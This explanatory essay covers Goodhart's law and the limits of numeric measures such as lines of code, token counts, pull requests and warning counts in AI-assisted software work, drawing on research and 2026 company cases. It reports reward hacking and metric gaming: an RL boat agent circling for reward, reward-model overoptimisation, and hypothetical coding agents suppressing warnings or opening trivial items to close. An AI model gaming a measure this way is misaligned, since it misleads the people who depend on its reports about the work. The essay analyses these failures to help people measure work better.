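# The Limits of Numeric Measures for Judging Quality in AI-Assisted Work

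## What a numeric proxy is and how it separates from the goal

A numeric proxy is a number people use in place of something they care about because the number is easier to obtain. Schools use average test scores as a proxy for learning, and software teams use closed tickets as a proxy for progress. Such numbers save time and are often informative, but they can improve while what they stand for stays the same or gets worse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that the importance of this failure depends on how much power goes into improving the proxy, and that it is especially serious for AI, which adds to that power. Most of the evidence on AI-assisted work comes from software, where people have measured it most closely, and may not apply to other kinds of work.

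Suppose a developer runs a small web application for booking hotel rooms. One evening she asks a coding agent to improve it and goes to bed. A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs code over many steps with little supervision. In the morning she finds a report that the agent has removed 212 warnings, changed 6,400 lines and closed 31 items on the to-do list. The agent has bundled its changes into a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared codebase that a reviewer accepts or sends back. The test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether the application behaves as expected, shows no failures. An AI judge (a language model that grades or compares pieces of work) has given the result 9 out of 10.

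The developer wanted guests to book rooms without trouble, and she wanted code that she could still change next month. The agent could have produced the same report overnight in two very different ways. It might have traced most of the warnings to a mishandled time zone and fixed it, or it might have added comments that switch the warnings off, reformatted several hundred files and closed old items that nobody had looked at for a year. To find out which it had done, she would need to read the code or watch guests use the site, which is the work she was using the numbers to avoid.

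The goal is what the developer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The count of warnings is a numeric proxy for part of that goal. A proxy becomes a target once a person or system is rewarded for improving it, trained to improve it or told to improve it. If the developer had written "get the warnings to zero" the evening before, the count would have been a target. The software would still have computed it in the same way, and only the optimisation pressure, which is how hard the process pushes on the number, would have changed.

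### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and Strathern's wording

The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, a former chief adviser to the Bank of England. Central banks had set targets for the quantity of money based on past relationships between money and the wider economy, and those relationships then broke down. In his own account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and property bust of 1973–74 would have done some damage anyway, but he was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the series the banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he therefore remarked, in what he meant as a "humorous, throwaway line", that any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

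The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view, arguably earlier, from studying social programmes. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) states it as two "pessimistic laws". The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one example, people in Chicago distrusted the voting figures, which officials guarded with elaborate precautions, but trusted the census figures, which had hardly any protection. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and money had long depended on the votes, while until recently no political decision had depended on the census.

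He also drew on a literature about Soviet factories. Total weight and number of items had both been useful summaries of a factory's output. Both were measured as accurately as before when planners made them official goals, but a nail factory would make only its largest nails when the goal was weight and only its smallest when the goal was the number of items.

The wording most people now quote comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence is more general than Goodhart's, which concerned a statistical relationship, and it omits Campbell's point that the work deteriorates along with the measure. Taken literally, it is also too strong, because some measures become less accurate when used as targets but are still well worth consulting. Identifying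 those measures requires examining the mechanisms.

### Four ways in which the relationship fails

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as what happens when the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapses under optimisation. They describe four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Their examples concern wind speeds, school tests and colonial India, but each type also occurs in AI-assisted work.

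Regressional failure occurs because an imperfect score reflects both the goal and noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. If a shopkeeper asks a language model for twenty product descriptions and keeps the one an AI judge grades highest, that description is probably both good and lucky in its grading. No inexact measure avoids this entirely, because its highest scores diverge from the goal.

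Extremal failure occurs when pressure pushes a number outside the range in which anyone observed its relationship with the goal. In a team whose members each change between 50 and 500 lines a day, more changed lines may well go with more progress, but nobody has seen whether this holds for 40,000 lines changed in one night. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two routes to this failure. The assumed relationship may have been a simplification that was accurate enough within the observed range, as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. Or the world may work differently past some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. Human review has a limit of that kind. A colleague who reads 300 lines with care will skim 40,000, so a lack of objections is weaker evidence of quality for the larger change. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the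 theory of artificial agents, points out that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change is sharp. The essay describes typical outputs as safe from this failure, which appears once a process optimises too hard and moves beyond them.

Causal failure happens when someone changes the number in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Warnings and defects in code often have a common cause, such as a programmer in a hurry, so few warnings are a sign of careful code as long as nobody interferes with them. If an agent deletes the warnings, the code is no better and the warning count is no longer a sign of its quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a possible example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long. A scoring model can then learn to favour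 length, and selecting by its scores produces longer answers that are no better.

The adversarial type requires another party with goals of its own. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a coding agent that receives credit for every closed item, and that can also open items, can open forty trivial items and close them all. In both cases, the people who set the reward treated the number of cobras or items as fixed, when the other party could increase it. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a version without a reward. A company that knows buyers compare language models on one public benchmark may release whichever of its candidate models happens to suit that benchmark. Buyers who choose by score are then partly selecting for a fit with the benchmark's quirks.

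The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair, because Goodhart described a relationship that broke when the authorities tried to use it for control, whereas luck inflates a winner's score even if nobody is trying to control anything. The regressional effect is still worth keeping in the list because it is present whenever people choose by an imperfect score, and a short calculation gives its size.

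### What selection does to a score

Let V be the true value of a piece of work and U its score, both measured relative to the average, so an ordinary attempt has 0 for both. The score is the true value plus noise, U = V + X. Assume that V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. We want to know the average true value of work with a given score u.

To answer, split V into a part that moves in step with the score and a remainder: V = kU + R. Choose the constant k so that R has no covariance with U. The covariance of V with U is var(V), because the noise is independent of the value. The covariance of kU with U is k times var(U), which equals k(var(V) + var(X)). The remainder has no covariance with U when these two are equal, so k = var(V)/(var(V) + var(X)). Since all the quantities are normal, a remainder with no covariance is fully independent of the score, and its average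 stays at zero whatever the score turns out to be. This leaves

E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)),

where the left-hand side stands for the average true value of work with the score u.

If value and noise vary equally, an output is worth half its score on average, so one that scores 3 is worth 1.5. The scorer in this model is unbiased and overrates work as often as it underrates it. High-scoring outputs are still worth less than their scores on average, because overrated work is more common among them.

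The fraction depends on how much the candidates differ from one another and on how good the scorer is. Twenty drafts that one model writes from one prompt may differ little in true value. If the variance of their true values is a quarter of the noise variance, the fraction falls to 0.2, and a draft that scores 3 has an expected true value of 0.6. Repeated grading helps if the errors are independent. Averaging four gradings cuts the noise variance to a quarter, so if the two variances were equal at the start, the expected true value of a draft that scores 3 rises from 1.5 to 2.4. But averaging doesn't remove an error that recurs in every grading, such as an AI judge's bias toward bullet points.

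Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse. In their paper of that name, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a person who takes value estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect disappointment, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate carries independent normal noise with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of which is error. Smith and Winkler recommend scaling each estimate down before acting on it, much as the formula does.

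Generating many attempts and keeping the one with the highest score adds selection pressure, because the highest score in a larger set lies further out in the tail. The table applies the formula to this procedure, with the variances of value and noise both set to one. The last column differs only in assuming that a fault in the scorer adds 20 unearned points to one attempt in a thousand.

| Attempts | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average true value with the rare fault |
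|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

With purely normal noise, more attempts keep producing better winners. The gap between the winner's score and its actual quality also grows, from 1.1 points at ten attempts to 2.3 at a thousand. Selecting by score also misses some good work, because the best of a hundred attempts is worth 2.5 on average but usually doesn't get the top score. Still, someone who has only the score should choose the top scorer and expect it to be worth less than its score, so Strathern's sentence goes too far in this case.

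Because of the rare scoring fault, generating more attempts can lead to worse work. With ten attempts, about one run in a hundred contains a faulty score, so the fault hardly matters. With a thousand, nearly two runs in three contain one, and the faulty attempt is then selected regardless of its quality. The developer who generates a thousand attempts ends up with worse work than the one who generates a hundred, but sees a far higher score.

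How a very high total splits between value and error depends on the tails of their distributions. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, extreme values become rare so quickly that a very high total almost has to come from both. If value and error are both normal with variance one, the most likely way to reach a total of 10 is 5 of each. If the error is instead heavy-tailed, so that large errors become rarer only with the cube of their size, the most likely way to reach 10 is about 0.3 of value and 9.7 of error. For a total of 100, the amount of value falls to about 0.03.

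The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) concludes that one can optimise at full speed when the error is light-tailed but should hold back when it is heavy-tailed. Its appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves that if the error has a heavy enough tail, and the value a sufficiently lighter one, extreme selection on the score does not improve the value. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score even goes with a lower value among the top scores.

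There is little evidence on whether real scores have such errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured the tails of reward models, the scoring models that developers use in training, and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warned that later sources of reward might differ, since heavy tails are common elsewhere. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that harm from further optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. It proposes a fixed limit on optimisation because nobody can tell in advance where the harm will begin. For the reward models tested, the measurements are stronger evidence than this conjecture. They are weaker evidence about test suites, where a single fault, such as a script that reports success when the tests fail to start, can add more points than any honest improvement.

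All of these results for independent errors favor the proxy in one respect, because they assume that a high error does not lower the value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes that assumption on purpose, since earlier work had already covered cases where pursuing one aim uses up what another aim needs.

### Work that the number leaves out

Time is what most often gets used up. Economists analysed the problem in connection with pay, where standard theory suggested that employers should tie wages to output. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employment contracts so often specify a fixed wage instead. Their model accounts for fixed wages even where good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

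A job consists of several tasks that compete for the same attention, and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort towards them and away from the rest. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer does better to pay a flat wage and give up the extra output that the bonus would have bought. In that case, the bonus does more harm when workers respond strongly to incentives, because each pound offered draws more attention away from the unmeasured tasks.

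Suppose someone has ten hours to spend on the booking application. They spend *a* hours on counted work, such as closing items on the list, and *b* hours on uncounted work, such as finding out why guests abandon their bookings. Let the value of the result be √(*ab*), one simple way to express that each kind of work is worth little without the other. Five hours of each give a value of 5. Switching to nine hours of counted work and one of uncounted work raises the count by 80% but lowers the value to 3.

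The value falls slowly at first as hours shift to counted work. Moving from five counted and five uncounted hours to six and four raises the count by 20% and lowers the value only from 5 to 4.9, a loss that no one would notice. At eight and two the value is 4, and at ten and zero it is 0. Mild pressure on the count therefore does almost no harm, which may encourage a manager to apply more. For a person who started with one counted hour and nine uncounted ones, pressure on the count would raise the value from 3 up to 5. A team that looked back over such a period would see the count and the value rising together, and might reasonably conclude that the count was a good thing to reward.

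The count in this example records *a* exactly, with no noise, so the remedies for the optimiser's curse would not help. *Take Goodhart Seriously* makes the strong general claim that when a proxy omits features the goal depends on, optimisation will give up arbitrarily large amounts of those features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. The square-root example is milder because the ten hours limit how much the count can rise. Theoretical work from 2020 by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, summarised in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), found that under certain assumptions, optimising a proxy built on only some of the relevant features can be arbitrarily bad in some cases.

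The model carries over from employees to coding agents with one adjustment. An agent does not tire or prefer one task to another, but the person running it has limited time and money, so each step used to close items is unavailable for other work. An agent is also more likely than a human to leave uncounted work out altogether. A human programmer who closes tickets all day will still notice that the booking page takes eleven seconds to load, and may mention it.

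### Where the pressure comes from

A numeric proxy can separate from its goal without anyone intending to deceive. This can result from any of at least four sources of pressure on the number: a person's pay, an agent's instructions, a model's training, or selection among finished outputs. When an AI system improves a number without improving the work, people often suspect it of cheating, and sometimes they are right.

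A numeric proxy can separate from its goal for a familiar reason: someone's pay or standing depends on the number. Campbell recounts a study of a government employment office in which supervisors first rated staff by the number of cases they handled, and the interviews became quick and ineffective. When supervisors instead rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who needed the service most. Under either system, a clerk could do this without falsifying any records and could correctly believe he was doing what his office had asked. A leaderboard that ranks employees by how many tokens (units of text) their AI tools process would put the same kind of pressure on them.

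Campbell's case from the schools of Texarkana shows that there is no sharp line between deliberate and innocent conduct. Private contractors were paid to teach children who had fallen behind, with payment based on each pupil's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to particular items on the final test, which most observers thought scandalous. They replied that the agreed goal had been defined as better scores on that one test. When Campbell wrote, people still debated whether drilling the children on similar items from other tests would have been acceptable. The children's test scores had been a fair indication of their schooling as long as the teaching aimed at general competence.

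An agent that receives a number as its instruction is in a similar position to the contractors. A coding agent told to bring the warnings to zero can repair the code behind each warning or insert a comment that silences it. Both satisfy the instruction, and the comment takes fewer steps. The developer considered the warnings useful and wanted their causes fixed, but she did not write this down, perhaps because a colleague would never have needed to be told. Because her instruction left out what she wanted, even a perfectly obedient agent could silence the warnings without fixing their causes.

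Training shapes a model before anyone gives it an instruction. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many courses of action, and the training procedure makes those that earned more reward more likely in future. The procedure cannot distinguish reward earned through good work from reward earned through a gap in the scoring. The standard illustration, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* repeats, is an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It learned to circle endlessly and collect rewards at checkpoints instead of finishing the race. Circling earned more reward, which explains the behavior without assuming a motive. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that the effect is robust across a wide range of simulated environments. The same reasoning applies to language models, which developers now also train on scores from rubrics, or lists of criteria for grading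 a piece of work.

The best-known measurements of this effect in language models date from 2022. Gao and colleagues studied reward models that stand in for human raters. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of the humans. They then optimised against the score of a proxy model, both through reinforcement learning and by picking the best of many answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the finding: the gold score first rose and then declined as the trained model moved away from its starting point. The fitted curve for reinforcement learning is R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of how far the model's outputs have moved, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and of its training data. The gold score peaks where log d equals α/β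 − 1, and training beyond that point lowers it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. Both studies used a model as the gold standard, so the curves show one automatic score diverging from another that its users trust more. Gao and colleagues cautioned against extrapolating from their results, since the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and later ones might not be.

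Intention is easiest to rule out when the source is selection among outputs. The winner in the table of attempts was overrated even though each attempt was an independent random draw, made without access to the score. A developer who asks for fifty versions of a page and keeps the one with the highest grade puts pressure on the grade. A company puts the same pressure on its count of closed items when it tries six coding agents for a month and renews the contract of the one that closed the most. Keeping the measure secret may stop an employee from working towards it, but it makes no difference in these cases because the selection happens after the work is finished.

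One night's work can involve several of these sources. The developer's agent may have been trained with rewards for passing tests, been told to reduce warnings, and produced five candidate changes from which a script kept the one with the highest grade. The pull request she opens in the morning has then been shaped by pressure to improve three different numbers, and she knowingly applied only one of those pressures.

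## Counting output: lines, pull requests and tokens

If a colleague had changed 6,400 lines of the booking application by hand, the developer could have concluded that the work had taken weeks and that the colleague had probably thought about it. She still could not have told whether the changes were any good. The agent changed the same number of lines in one night from a one-sentence instruction, so the line count was not evidence of similar thought.

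Volume counts used to be informative because volume took human time. A line count is the number of lines a change adds and deletes, and somebody had to make those edits. A pull request count is the number of changes proposed or, if it covers only merged requests, the number that entered the codebase. Each request took an author time to prepare and a colleague time to read. A token count is the amount of text an AI model read and wrote for someone. When people mostly typed questions and read the answers, their own speed limited that number too. Agents keep working when nobody is there, so all these counts can now grow without anyone paying attention.

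### Lines of code

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, from February 2026, Carlini reported a much larger line count. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models he used, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced about 100,000 lines for just under $20,000, or roughly 20 cents a line. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three families of processor.

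Carlini listed the compiler's faults in the same post. Its assembler and linker, which handle the last steps of producing a program, were still buggy, so he used those of GCC, an established compiler, for his demonstration. The compiler also relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Even with every optimisation switched on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC with every optimisation off. Carlini called the quality of the agents' Rust code reasonable but "nowhere near the quality of what an expert Rust programmer might produce". New features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked, and he tried hard to remove several of the limitations but did not fully succeed.

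None of this makes the compiler a failure. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But the line count supports neither Lattner's praise nor Carlini's reservations, because a compiler that outperformed GCC and one that failed to build anything could each have had 100,000 lines.

A better version of the program might well have been shorter. Carlini noticed that code written by language models often re-implements functions that already exist, and he gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates. Each merge made the program shorter, so if he had ranked his agents by lines added, that agent would have come last. Counting changed lines does not solve the problem, because an agent that writes a 200-line duplicate and later deletes it has changed 400 lines and left the program as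 it was.

A low count can mislead too. Reviewers may read a small change as a sign of care, because a human programmer often has to read a lot of code to find the right three lines to change. Suppose guests abroad see the wrong arrival date on the booking site. An agent could add one line that shifts the date on the confirmation page but leaves the invoices and reminder emails wrong. Correcting how the application stores dates would be a better fix, but it might mean editing fourteen files and so look less careful. If the developer has told the agent to keep its changes small, it is more likely to choose the one-line change.

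Reviewers can read small changes in full, but programmers can also split their work into small changes just to raise a count. A programmer whose manager counts pull requests can submit one change as five. A programmer whose manager counts lines has no reason to do this, so the same work can appear as five pull requests on one team and one on another.

### The token leaderboards of 2026

In early April 2026 the news site The Information reported that a Meta employee had built an internal leaderboard called Claudeonomics. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) recounts that it tracked how many tokens each of the company's more than 85,000 employees used and displayed the top 250, with titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the highest-ranked user accounted for 281 billion of them. That user's total is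 about 130 times what Carlini's agents used to write the compiler, although AI models differ in how they divide text into tokens. Munis estimated that this person's use could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

Munis reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard went offline two days after the news broke. A notice on the page said this was because someone had shared its data outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had chosen to take the page down without being asked. Neither explanation mentions wasted tokens, so the Meta case is weak evidence that anyone withdrew a count because people had inflated it.

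Amazon's case is stronger, though the company and its employees gave different accounts. Employees had built a ranking called KiroRank, which scored staff on their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI tool for developers. In May the Financial Times reported that people were inflating their token use. According to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026), some employees said colleagues were running unnecessary tasks through MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents. Other unnamed employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the ranking. One said they did so after management told them they were not using AI enough.

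Amazon shut down its KiroRank leaderboard on 29 May, according to Fortune (2026). The company's announcement said that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging employees to use AI tools, 404 Media reported. Several employees suspected that Amazon had closed it because it was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that its creators had "good intentions" but that the dashboard had ended up adding costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. A company spokesperson said that KiroRank had been a beta project and never an approved tool.

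*'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had evidently told employees their token use would not affect their performance reviews. Several told the Financial Times that they feared managers were watching it anyway. If they described their motives correctly, a count can become a target without any formal reward if people believe someone important is watching. Amazon now tracks what it calls normalised deployments, a measure of how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. This is closer to the goal, but somebody has to decide which code is useful.

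### A company that doubled its pull requests

Pull requests are harder to inflate than tokens because a reviewer normally has to accept them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer emailed its engineers in June 2025 with a goal of doubling productivity through AI within twelve months. The company's official measure of progress, stated in the email, was merged pull requests per engineer per month.

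The researchers obtained records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers had started using AI tools at different times, the researchers could compare each developer's monthly output before and after they started, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of that increase can be credited to AI. The researchers' main estimate is an increase of about 12% when a developer first used the tools, growing to 46% at April 2026 usage levels. Two stricter methods gave average effects of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that those methods understate an effect that grows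 with use.

Because everyone knew the target, the researchers looked for signs that developers had met it without a real gain in output. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting work into more pull requests would have made each one smaller. Output barely changed soon after the announcement, when pressure from management should have had an effect. New features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole, so routine maintenance does not explain the increase. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain.

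These checks make gaming an unlikely explanation, but they are much weaker evidence that the company got twice as much of what it wanted. The number of lines per pull request rose while the number of files did not, and He and colleagues suggest that AI may write more verbose code. The extra bug fixes may have repaired old defects or defects in the new code, and the researchers could not tell which from the records. They also capped the size of the largest pull requests, because a few that contained many generated or copied-in files would otherwise have dominated the line totals.

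### Review as the bottleneck

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mostly by handing review to software, as these approximate shares show.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
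| a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was also growing. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

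At the worst point in 2025, one in ten of the company's pull requests took longer than 66 hours from the first saved change to the final decision. That figure then improved because fewer changes went through the slow queue. Careful review had not become faster. Among merged pull requests on which a human had commented, the slowest tenth took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

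Evidence from open-source projects suggests that whether a pull request gets human review depends more on how much its contributor submits than on whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate for those with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Similarly, He et al. found that among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the others to get a human review.

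*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that a human and an AI system produced together closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code received faster and lighter approval than core members, who know the code best, so familiarity with the code does not seem to explain the lack of review.

### What merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues also examined two numbers that companies often use as signs of quality. One is the merge rate, the share of pull requests that enter the codebase. It fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers regard as essentially flat, and AI-authored changes merged about as often as others. But the merge rate reflects quality only to the extent that reviewers reject bad work. If the work gets worse and reviewers become less strict, the rate can stay the same. The researchers make the same objection,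 and review at this company had plainly become lighter.

The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one, is better evidence because it depends on what happened after the code was accepted. If many of the changes had been broken, the rate should have risen. It declined slightly, which counts in favour of the AI-assisted code.

Still, a rate can fall while the number of failures rises. The researchers estimate that, at the usage levels of April 2026, each developer had 40% more reverts and 80% more pull requests, so the share of reverts fell by about a fifth. The number of failures matters to users, because each one affects them. Teams also fix many defects with a new change instead of a revert, and they rarely revert code just because it is hard to understand.

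To catch some of those repairs, He and colleagues checked whether authors soon opened a bug fix in the same repository. Authors did so within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-authored change, but they also opened new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly. They could not rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain, because none of these measures would detect it during the study.

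### From activity to releases and downloads

Another approach is to follow the work until it reaches the people it is for. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of releases, the versions that developers publish for users, by only 30%. Downloads showed no corresponding rise. MIT Sloan reported the findings in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

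At the upper end of that range, developers put more than twice as much activity into each release as before. Some of that activity may have gone into larger or better releases, and some into code that was never released. The number of releases doesn't show which of these happened. Unlike a line count, it does reflect someone's decision that the software was ready to publish. But a release may contain a year's work or a corrected spelling mistake, and a team can publish more often just by changing its schedule.

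Downloads come closer to measuring benefit to users, because they depend on someone outside the team wanting the software. But they also depend on publicity, competing products and how many people need such a program. If every developer publishes more and the number of users stays the same, the average release will get fewer downloads even if it is better than before. An improved version may also please existing users without adding downloads. So the flat downloads do not show that the extra code was poor, only that a 180% rise in activity is not evidence of a 180% rise in benefit to users.

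### What volume counts are good for

In a memo that Amazon published in October 2026, its engineering leaders argued for keeping volume counts such as token use and code changes, though they wrote, "We are all aware of how deeply flawed these metrics are." *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the leaders used such measures because long-term outcomes can arrive late and are hard to isolate. The leaders also said that the numbers had correlated well with the outputs that matter, and that engineers could use them, with care, when thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance. That summer, Amazon had told Fortune that it discouraged using token counts to measure developer productivity.

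The correlation may be real and still be weak evidence of what the tokens achieved. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already opening far more pull requests than other developers before they used the AI tools. Comparing adopters with everyone else would have made this existing difference look like an effect of AI, so the researchers compared each developer with their own past output.

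Low counts support firmer conclusions than high ones. An engineer who has used no tokens has not used the tool, but one who has used billions may have built a compiler or left an agent running in a loop. The memo's advice to managers partly reflects this. It recommends looking at teams in the lowest tenth of AI adoption to learn why they are not using AI effectively, and at teams in the highest tenth to check whether heavy use brings matching gains in delivery. It also asks engineers whose work does not benefit from AI to document why, and it treats the lack of benefit as a finding rather than a fault in the engineer.

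There is a case for temporarily rewarding use. Gil Luria, a technology analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, worried about the incentives at Amazon but said that most people will not change how they work without an incentive. If the goal is only to get people to try a tool, the number who have tried it is a reasonable target, but the total number of tokens is not, because it keeps rising after everyone has tried the tool.

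Token counts are most reliable as a measure of cost, because AI companies charge by the token. At the company with the doubling target, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Spending per pull request therefore grew more than tenfold. To judge whether the spending was worthwhile, a manager needs both the token count and a sense of what the pull requests were worth.

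Counts of pull requests are just as useful for planning review. The same records provided evidence that output had doubled and that human review had decreased. The fall in the number of review comments was informative because nobody had asked reviewers to write more or fewer. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside their targets for output. This would direct some effort to work that the original target left out, but it would also give reviewers a reason to write "looks good" under changes they had not read. The share of pull requests with a human comment would then recover without any more reading.

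## Reducing error counts, warnings and complexity scores

The developer's morning report also listed 212 removed warnings, but the application may not have 212 fewer faults than it had the evening before. The number looks like better evidence than 6,400 changed lines, because each warning points to a particular place in the code where something may be wrong. However, we can't assume that every warning marked a fault or that every removal was a repair, partly because of how the tools produce their numbers.

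### How the tools produce their counts

A compiler reports an error when it cannot translate the code, for instance because the code passes text to a part that accepts only numbers. It reports a warning when it can translate the code but finds a pattern that often goes with mistakes. The number of errors is a poor guide to the number of mistakes. One missing bracket can make the compiler misread everything after it and print forty messages, which all disappear when someone adds the bracket. A compiler may also stop before it reaches later mistakes, so correcting one error can reveal ten more and raise the count even though the code has improved.

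A linter performs static analysis, which means it inspects code automatically without running it. It checks the code against a list of rules, such as a rule against unused variables, and reports every violation. The count depends on the rules as much as on the code. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched about 1.35 million lines that people and agents had added to public projects for patterns that suggest security flaws. An early version of one pattern, meant to find unsafe ways of opening files, also matched ordinary references from one source file to another. This inflated the count for that class of flaw roughly 150-fold until Kraishan corrected the pattern.

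The best-known measure of code complexity is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It is the number of independent paths through a function, a named block of code that other code can run. If the function is drawn as a diagram with a node for each step and an arrow for each possible move from one step to another, its complexity is E − N + 2, where E is the number of arrows and N is the number of nodes. Tools usually get the same result by counting branches, the points where the code can take one of two paths, and adding one.

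Suppose a function on the booking site gives a full refund to guests who cancel a week ahead, half to those who cancel a day ahead and nothing to the rest. Its complexity is 3, one more than its number of branches. The diagram gives the same result. It has six nodes (two checks, three outcomes and an end) and seven arrows, and 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. A function without branches has a complexity of 1 however long it is. A related measure, cognitive complexity, adds a penalty for branches inside other branches, which are harder to follow.

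High complexity is a reasonable warning sign, because developers have to understand and test each path. But the tools have no information about what the function is for. If the hotel had promised full refunds up to two days ahead, the refund function would be wrong but would still have a complexity of 3 and no warnings.

### How a count can reach zero while the fault remains

Most linters let a programmer silence a warning, because rules also match harmless code. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that first decides whether a warning is justified and then either repairs the code or suppresses the warning. SonarQube, the analyser it uses, offers two ways to suppress warnings in Java code. A comment hides every warning on one line, and an annotation hides one rule's warnings throughout a method or a whole class. The agent is instructed to prefer the comment, because a broad annotation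 can hide several warnings at once, including warnings about code not yet written. An agent that aimed only to lower the count would do better with the annotation, because the count would fall to zero and stay there even as the code got worse.

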